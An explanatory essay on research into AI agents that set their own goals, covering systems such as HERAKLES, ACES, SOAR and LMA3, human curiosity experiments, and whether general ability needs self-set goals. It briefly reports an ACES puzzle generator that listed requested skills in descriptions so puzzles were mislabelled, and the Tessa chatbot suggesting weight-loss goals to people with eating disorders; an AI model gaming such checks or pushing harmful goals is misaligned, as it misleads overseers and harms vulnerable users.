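Even when an agent chooses its goals well, each harder goal can take longer to learn than the last. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) splits the agent in two so that it can build on what it has mastered. Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, plans by picking subgoals, and a network of only two million parameters carries them out with elementary actions such as moving and collecting.

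At first the planner can rely only on the elementary actions. When the planner and the small network achieve a goal together, the full sequence of actions becomes training data for the small network, which gradually learns to achieve that goal by itself. The planner can then use that skill as a single step. The system uses a success predictor like MAGELLAN's to decide which skills to offer the planner. It occasionally offers an unreliable skill so that the small network can practise it.

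Carta and colleagues tested HERAKLES in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, with 17 goals that mostly build on one another. Over 250,000 steps, the other methods improved faster at first but levelled off after the easy goals, while HERAKLES kept improving and got as far as making a stone pickaxe. BOSS, which also chains skills with a language model, got no further than placing a table.

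HERAKLES was also good at repeating what it knew. It collected one piece of wood in 92% of attempts and four pieces, which it had never practised, in 91%. A language model that chose every elementary action itself fell from 80% to 7%. This simpler agent was better at making a wooden pickaxe, succeeding 75% of the time against 47% for HERAKLES. But it never made a wooden sword, an unpractised goal that differs only in the last action, while HERAKLES succeeded 40% of the time. HERAKLES's results for both tools varied widely between its five runs, so its 47% and 40% are rough figures.

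The researchers supplied the goals for HERAKLES, as with MAGELLAN. Carta and colleagues named this as a limitation and suggested connecting it to a system that generates goals.

The group has also used language models for the older, knowledge-based kind of curiosity. In *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025), one language model predicts what will happen next in a text world, using written hypotheses about things such as how plants grow. A second language model revises the hypotheses. A separate agent looks for events that the first model predicts badly with the current hypotheses, but no part of the system sets its own goals. When scripted agents gathered the evidence, the hypotheses improved every type of prediction.

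### Puzzles and programs

Programs suit this research because a computer can check whether they work, without a fallible judge like GPT-3.5. In *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models*, Pourcel, Colas and colleagues (2023) built ACES, a system whose goals are kinds of puzzle to write. The published version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2024.

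ACES picks a combination of programming skills, such as recursion plus geometry, from a list of 20. It shows a language model three existing puzzles that need similar skills and asks for a harder one that needs exactly this combination. A solver, also a language model, then tries the new puzzle 50 times. ACES discards the puzzle if every attempt fails and otherwise scores it by the share that fail, so a puzzle solved once in 50 attempts gets 98 out of 100. ACES then prompts a language model again to label the skills that the puzzle actually needs.

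In 6,400 attempts, ACES and a close variant filled as many as 700 of the 21,700 possible combinations, far more than the methods without targets. Eleven language models averaged 60% success on an established set of programming problems and 19% on the variant's puzzles. In the talk *Open-ended generation of diverse solvable coding problems with autotelic generative models*, Oudeyer presented ACES as an automatic generator of benchmarks and reported that models' scores on its puzzles correlated strongly with their scores on a recent, high-quality set written by people.

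Variety was harder to measure than difficulty. In early experiments, the generator wrote simple puzzles and listed the requested skills in their descriptions, even though solving them did not require those skills. The labeller then tagged the puzzles with the listed skills. A later account, *AI Finds A Way* (2026), adds that this happened when the archive started with only three puzzles, and that most of the categories appeared to be full. Pourcel and colleagues reduced the problem by having a model describe each puzzle without seeing the target skills. They also measured variety with tools that ACES had not used, and ACES still scored higher than the other methods.

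Unlike ACES, which writes problems but does not train its models on them, SOAR trains a language model on its own attempts to solve existing problems. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns one into the other. For each task, the model writes 3,000 candidate programs and makes 3,000 attempts to repair the promising ones. It then trains on the results, and the cycle repeats.

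Relabelling also applies here, because a program that fails its task is still a correct solution to a different task, that of producing the grids it did produce. In one comparison on the training tasks, a model solved 29.3% before any such training, 34.7% after training on its correct programs alone, and 36.5% after training on a relabelled mix of its best and worst attempts. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came without relabelling.

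On the 400 public test tasks, the best single model's score rose from 26.25% to 45.5%, and pooling the answers of five models gave 52%. These were strong results for openly available models in 2025, but they don't show what the best models score on ARC-AGI-1 now. SOAR improves itself on tasks that people have set. Its relabelled tasks are new, but they come from failed attempts, and the system did not choose them as goals. Pourcel and colleagues left the deliberate generation of new problems to future work.

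### Are borrowed goals the agent's own?

If GPT-3.5 both proposes LMA3's goals and decides when the agent has met them, it is unclear in what sense the goals belong to the agent. The group's 2022 definition counts whatever mechanism picks the goals as part of the agent, so by that definition GPT-3.5 is part of LMA3 and the goals are LMA3's own.

Colas and colleagues gave a more interesting answer in the LMA3 paper, which is that people borrow their goals too. A learner starts with other people's goals, modifies and combines them, and perhaps influences what others want. This is a good reply to the view that a goal has to originate with the agent, because hardly any human goal would meet that requirement.

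It does not explain how an agent makes a borrowed goal its own. A child who takes up the piano may get bored, or find that they prefer the drums. LMA3 has no equivalent. Its successes change the list of goals in the prompt, but GPT-3.5 itself learns nothing from 10,000 episodes in the kitchen, and the agent never drops a goal because it has stopped improving at it. MAGELLAN's preferences do shift with its own progress, and it can adapt when new goals replace old ones, but people still have to supply the goals. None of these systems both invents its goals and chooses among them by learning progress.

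LMA3 also draws on human culture without contributing anything that people or other agents take up. And its language model may be a poor stand-in for people, as *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) suggests.

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) raises a broader objection that would apply even to a system combining LMA3 with MAGELLAN. In autotelic methods, an engineered signal or generator, such as one based on novelty or learning progress, still determines what counts as progress. This alone doesn't make the goals someone else's, since children have goals of their own even though they didn't design their curiosity. It matters more for how far the agent can develop, because the agent will tend to neglect any skill that its designers' measure misses.

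## Does general ability require self-set goals?

Oudeyer's group has built agents that set their own goals, but this doesn't show that a capable agent must do so. Three claims about self-set goals are easy to confuse. The weakest is that they help an agent learn. A stronger claim is that an agent needs them for open-ended learning, in which it keeps learning new skills without a fixed list of tasks. The strongest is that general intelligence requires them.

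The group's robot arms and IMAGINE support the weakest claim, at least in worlds that suit it. Work outside the group supports a related claim about curiosity. According to *Success rate of robots with and without curiosity* (2026), a chart from OIST, a graduate university in Okinawa, robots rewarded for satisfying their curiosity learned to obey commands significantly faster than robots that weren't. The difference was clearest on complex commands such as "push left magenta dumbbell". The study behind the chart, *Curiosity-driven development of action and language in robots through self-exploration*, trained robots on 60 commands and tested them on another 120. People wrote all 180, so these robots were curious but didn't set their own goals.

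### What Oudeyer has said

In the 2022 survey that Oudeyer co-wrote, Colas and colleagues attributed the stronger claim to "developmental approaches", which hold that "only" autotelic agents can build up open-ended repertoires of skills. They also wrote, without attributing it to anyone, that agents "must be autotelic", but this was about a problem they had defined as having no goals supplied from outside, which makes the claim close to true by definition.

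Other statements are milder. In 2008, Oudeyer and Kaplan called intrinsic motivation "a crucial mechanism" for open-ended cognitive development, but intrinsic motivation is not quite the same as setting one's own goals. In his 2023 talk *Autotelic agents, open-endedness and applications*, Oudeyer presented inventing one's own goals as one of the mechanisms that enable such development, with language and culture guiding it. In *Autotelic Curiosity*, a notice for a talk by Colas, HIIT says only that autotelic agents "can" build open-ended repertoires.

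Oudeyer does not claim in any of these works that general ability requires self-set goals, and he rejects the idea of a context-independent general intelligence. In *Development, evolution and complex systems*, a commentary from about 2014, he called belief in such an intelligence one of the two major mistakes of AI research. He argued that people are good at what their surroundings demand, such as reading social behaviour, and bad at solving differential equations numerically. He also argued from learning theory that a learner with limited time can solve hard problems only if it has biases, which suit it to some problems more than others.

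Oudeyer repeated the point in an interview, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (Eppe and Oudeyer, 2021), saying that artificial general intelligence "does not exist" and that he preferred to speak of "human-like intelligence". He argued that the human environment is distinctive because culture keeps changing it. Children have to learn the rules of new games, tools and social customs throughout their lives, and a machine meant to be intelligent among people would have to do the same.

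### The argument in steps

These works together suggest an argument for the stronger claim:

1. A learner in a changing culture must acquire skills that nobody specified when they built it.
2. Its designers cannot write a goal and a reward for every such skill.
3. The learner must therefore produce goals of its own.
4. Most possible goals are trivial, impossible or useless to practise yet, and time is short, so the learner must also choose among them well. Learning progress is the group's main proposal for how.

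The third step does not follow from the second. Designers may be unable to supply every goal in advance, but parents, teachers and users can supply new ones as they arise. Children get many of their goals this way, as the group emphasised in its work on LMA3.

A learner might also do without goals. *Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes societies of simulated agents that have curiosity but no goals, and points to earlier simulations in which agents organised events and found new uses for tools. This is only a proposal, and the AIBO shows one weakness of learning without goals. It could not bite its toy on request, whereas goals let an agent turn a discovery into a skill it can use again when needed.

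### Do people follow their learning progress?

People are the main evidence that the fourth step can work, since they acquire skills nobody planned for them. But in the 2021 interview, Oudeyer said "we are not sure it's actually working like this in humans". On his home page, he says his 2026 review, *Curiosity*, covers what science knows about the subject, the main open questions, and the implications for education and AI.

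The group's best-known test is an online game. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues showed 382 people four families of cartoon monsters. On each turn, a player picked a family, saw one of its members, guessed which of two foods it liked, and found out whether the guess was right. In the easiest family, the monsters differed in one feature, which determined the answer. The next family added an irrelevant feature, and the third required players to combine two features. In the fourth, the answers were random, so players could not learn to predict them.

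After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 free choices. The researchers asked 196 players to learn as much as possible and told them to expect a test. They told the other 186 to play whatever they liked.

| Family | Share of choices, players told to learn | Share of choices, players left free |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 21% | 33% |
| One feature, one distraction | 19% | 21% |
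| Two features combined | 23% | 22% |
| Random | 37% | 23% |

Neither group seems to have chosen activities purely for learning progress. The players expecting a test spent over a third of their turns on the one family where progress was impossible, and the free players tended to choose the easiest. But individuals differed widely within these averages. Among the free players, 52 mastered all three learnable families although nobody had asked them to, compared with 88 of those told to learn.

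Ten and colleagues then fitted models to the players' choices. The best-fitting models included both a player's percentage of correct answers and learning progress, measured as the recent change in that percentage. Players used the percentage to avoid easy families and progress to avoid the unlearnable one. Learning progress therefore helps explain what people chose, but the better fit doesn't show that it was the main influence among several. Players who preferred intermediate difficulty tended to learn most, but a statistical model combining this preference with players' instructions and early scores explained only about 16% of the variation in final performance.

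The game also doesn't test the third step, because its players chose among four activities the researchers had made and didn't have to invent their own.

Later studies found similar effects, usually alongside an effect of novelty. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, had 102 children guess where characters were hiding in a touchscreen game. The children preferred characters that were newer to them and on which they were making more progress, and those who cared more about progress learned better. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were learning more from it.

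The most serious challenge is that people can be drawn to noise. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people to move through a network of 61 images by clicking on disks. Three images carried prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and each participant had to find a prize five times. One branch led to 50 images that followed one another at random, like the television static that would trap a robot rewarded for its errors.

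The researchers built the network so that participants would keep finding the same prize. Those who had found the 2-franc prize kept going back into the random area, and their searches did not get shorter over the later rounds. A learner interested in information would have stopped going back, and presumably so would one interested in learning progress. A model based on novelty-seeking reproduced the participants' behavior. Of the 57 participants in the analysis, 30 could reconstruct the whole route to the prize, so they weren't simply lost.

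The participants were looking for money, though, and those with the smallest prize had reason to hope for a better one, which limits what the experiment shows about free play. But some who had already found the 4-franc prize also explored the random area, where they had nothing more to gain.

The learning-progress theory also has no standard mechanism, and several different algorithms could count as versions of it, according to the theoretical review *The Curious U*. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argued that the formula used by Poli and colleagues may be suboptimal, and called for experiments that could distinguish between the versions. Until someone runs them, two studies that both report an effect of learning progress may have found evidence for different rules.

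Following one's curiosity doesn't always help learning either. In *No evidence for curiosity-driven information selection advantage in infants' novel word learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2026) found no evidence that choosing information out of curiosity helped children aged 20 to 23 months learn new words.

Better evidence about people would still not show that self-set goals are necessary for general ability. Bownds (2026), in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, quotes a study by Poli and others that measured curiosity in 275 infants and built similar mechanisms into artificial neural networks. The networks chose which of 20 cognitive tasks to train on, under physical constraints like those of a brain. The researchers concluded that curiosity and these constraints were "sufficient" for complex cognitive abilities to emerge, but something else might be sufficient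 too.

### The objection from language models

Language models became broadly capable in a different way, first by learning to predict text that people wrote and then by training on tasks that people or programs set for them. In February 2021, when the journalist Agnès Vernet interviewed Oudeyer for *Mind of an AI*, his example of the "astonishing tasks" such models could do was answering a simple question. They now write software, prove new theorems and answer expert questions in many fields, which makes the objection much stronger than it was then.

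The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) discusses two current research systems, The AI Scientist and AlphaEvolve, which use language models to propose hypotheses and improve programs over long stretches of work. Such systems choose subgoals along the way, but people still define the problem and the measure of success.

Language models undermine the second step of the argument, which assumes that each skill needs its own goal and reward. They were trained on a single objective, predicting the next word, which a programmer can write in a few lines, and they acquired many skills that nobody had listed.

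One reply is that the text came from people pursuing their own goals. They wrote recipes, proofs and repair manuals because they wanted to cook, prove or repair something, and a model trained on that text inherits what they learned. This fits Oudeyer's view of culture, in which language passes inventions on to people who didn't make them. But the reply only explains where the skills came from. Even if it is right, a learner can become capable without setting goals, provided that others set them first.

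A better reply is that having many skills is different from continuing to acquire them. A language model whose weights no longer change can have a very wide range of skills and still retain nothing from the work it does today. The stronger claim was always about continued learning, so a broadly skilled model does not refute it. However, companies keep training new models, and engineers pick new tasks after seeing where the last model failed. The company and its models together keep acquiring skills, with people choosing many of the goals.

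Language models therefore count heavily against the strongest claim, in any ordinary sense of "general ability". The claim about open-ended learning still stands, but it hasn't been decisively tested. A decisive test would have to run for a long time and count the new skills acquired by a learner that sets its own goals and by one that gets them from people.

### Where does the agent end?

Whether an agent sets its own goals also depends on what one counts as part of the agent. The 2022 survey counts Agent57, the Atari program, as autotelic if the mechanism that picks its mixture of rewards is considered part of the agent. Colas and colleagues noted that many other systems qualify if one redraws the boundary in the same way. One could similarly treat the software that a company uses to pick a language model's next training task as part of the model, and then the model would set its own goals.

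On this reading, any successful learner contains something that picks its goals, so no counterexample could refute the claim that open-ended learning needs self-set goals, and the claim predicts nothing. The survey avoids this problem by treating autotelic agents as more or less advanced, depending on how much about their goals they learn for themselves. An experimenter could then test whether agents that learn more about their goals also keep acquiring skills for longer.

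Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, instead ask whether an agent's choices depend on what it expects to learn. They would call a language-model agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
- It chooses actions partly for the improvement it expects from them.
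- It keeps the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text it can currently read.

Open-ended curiosity adds a fifth condition, that the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

They argue that current agents mostly vary how they sample from a fixed model. An agent studying a new material might generate dozens of hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict the result of each experiment under each hypothesis, then run the experiment that best distinguished between the hypotheses.

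One objection is that a language model's predictions improve as it reads the results of its actions, even though its weights stay the same. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions. But the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn from them, and it loses the improvement when the observations leave the context. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, but usually between tasks, which is too late to guide the current investigation.

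They found no system that meets all five conditions. By their account, WorldLLM, from Oudeyer's group, meets the first four, but people define the space of hypotheses it explores. Rewarding prediction error worked best in that system, and a version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate.

The paper argues about definitions and proposes tests, such as wiping an agent's context and checking whether its predictions remain accurate. It gives no evidence that agents need curiosity to be capable, and it describes some of the systems that fall short as doing impressive work.

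### Do language models choose goals as people do?

If language models learn human goals from human text, they might also choose their goals as people do. Gaia Molinaro and three colleagues tested this in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, using data on 175 people from an earlier study that Oudeyer co-wrote. On each of 144 turns in a potion-brewing game, players picked one of six potions as their goal, tried a sequence of two or four ingredients, and learned whether it was right. They then took a surprise test on all six recipes and on two new ones that they could infer from the others. Nobody had asked them to learn the recipes or offered them extra pay for it.

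Five models played a text version of the game 50 times each. People succeeded on 40% of their turns while learning and 64% in the test on the six familiar potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B outscored people while learning, but their scores dropped significantly in the test because they had tended to find a recipe that worked and keep brewing it. Seeking learning progress would discourage this, since a player makes no further progress on a potion it has mastered. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, did poorly throughout.

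Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, scoring almost perfectly on the familiar recipes and picking easy potions about as often as people, who did so 61% of the time. But it spread its choices less evenly over the six potions than people did, and its 50 runs varied less than the 175 people. On all the measures combined, each model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another.

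The models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Three of the models scored higher when asked to reason step by step, but their choices still weren't human-like overall. The conclusions also held for the newer GPT-5.4. Like the monster game, the experiment offers a short list of goals and doesn't test the ability to invent new ones. It does show that a model can learn a lot about what people want and still choose goals that teach it little.

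### Is it safe to let agents choose their goals?

An agent rewarded only for learning progress has no reason to avoid harmful goals. A robot may improve as quickly at smashing plates as at stacking them, and one of the goals LMA3 collected was "waste food". Oudeyer acknowledged a version of this problem in the interview with Vernet. He said other kinds of curiosity would suit robots exploring the sea floor or Mars better than the human kind, if only to keep the robots from making dangerous choices.

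In an undated Bluesky post, Oudeyer said his research programme includes the question of how to align agents that set their own goals with their social environment. His remarks in the Eppe and Oudeyer interview suggest one approach. Very young children guess what others are trying to do and offer to help before they have mastered language, and he complained that few AI researchers were trying to build this ability.

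Oudeyer also worries about people's goals. In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Desvaux, Abdelghani and Oudeyer (2026) warn that the default ways of interacting with language models put curiosity-driven learning at risk, because students may use the models to avoid thinking.

Molinaro and colleagues are more critical of letting models choose goals. They argue that serious safety concerns typically come from what models do when given full autonomy, while most benchmarks measure what models can do. Their example is Tessa, a chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association suspended after it began suggesting weight-loss goals to people with eating disorders. They don't think machines should always copy human choices, but they warn against ignoring how far machines' choices diverge from people's. That warning applies to LMA3, which uses a language model both to represent human interests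 and to judge whether the agent has succeeded, so the model's mistakes about what people want would go unchecked.
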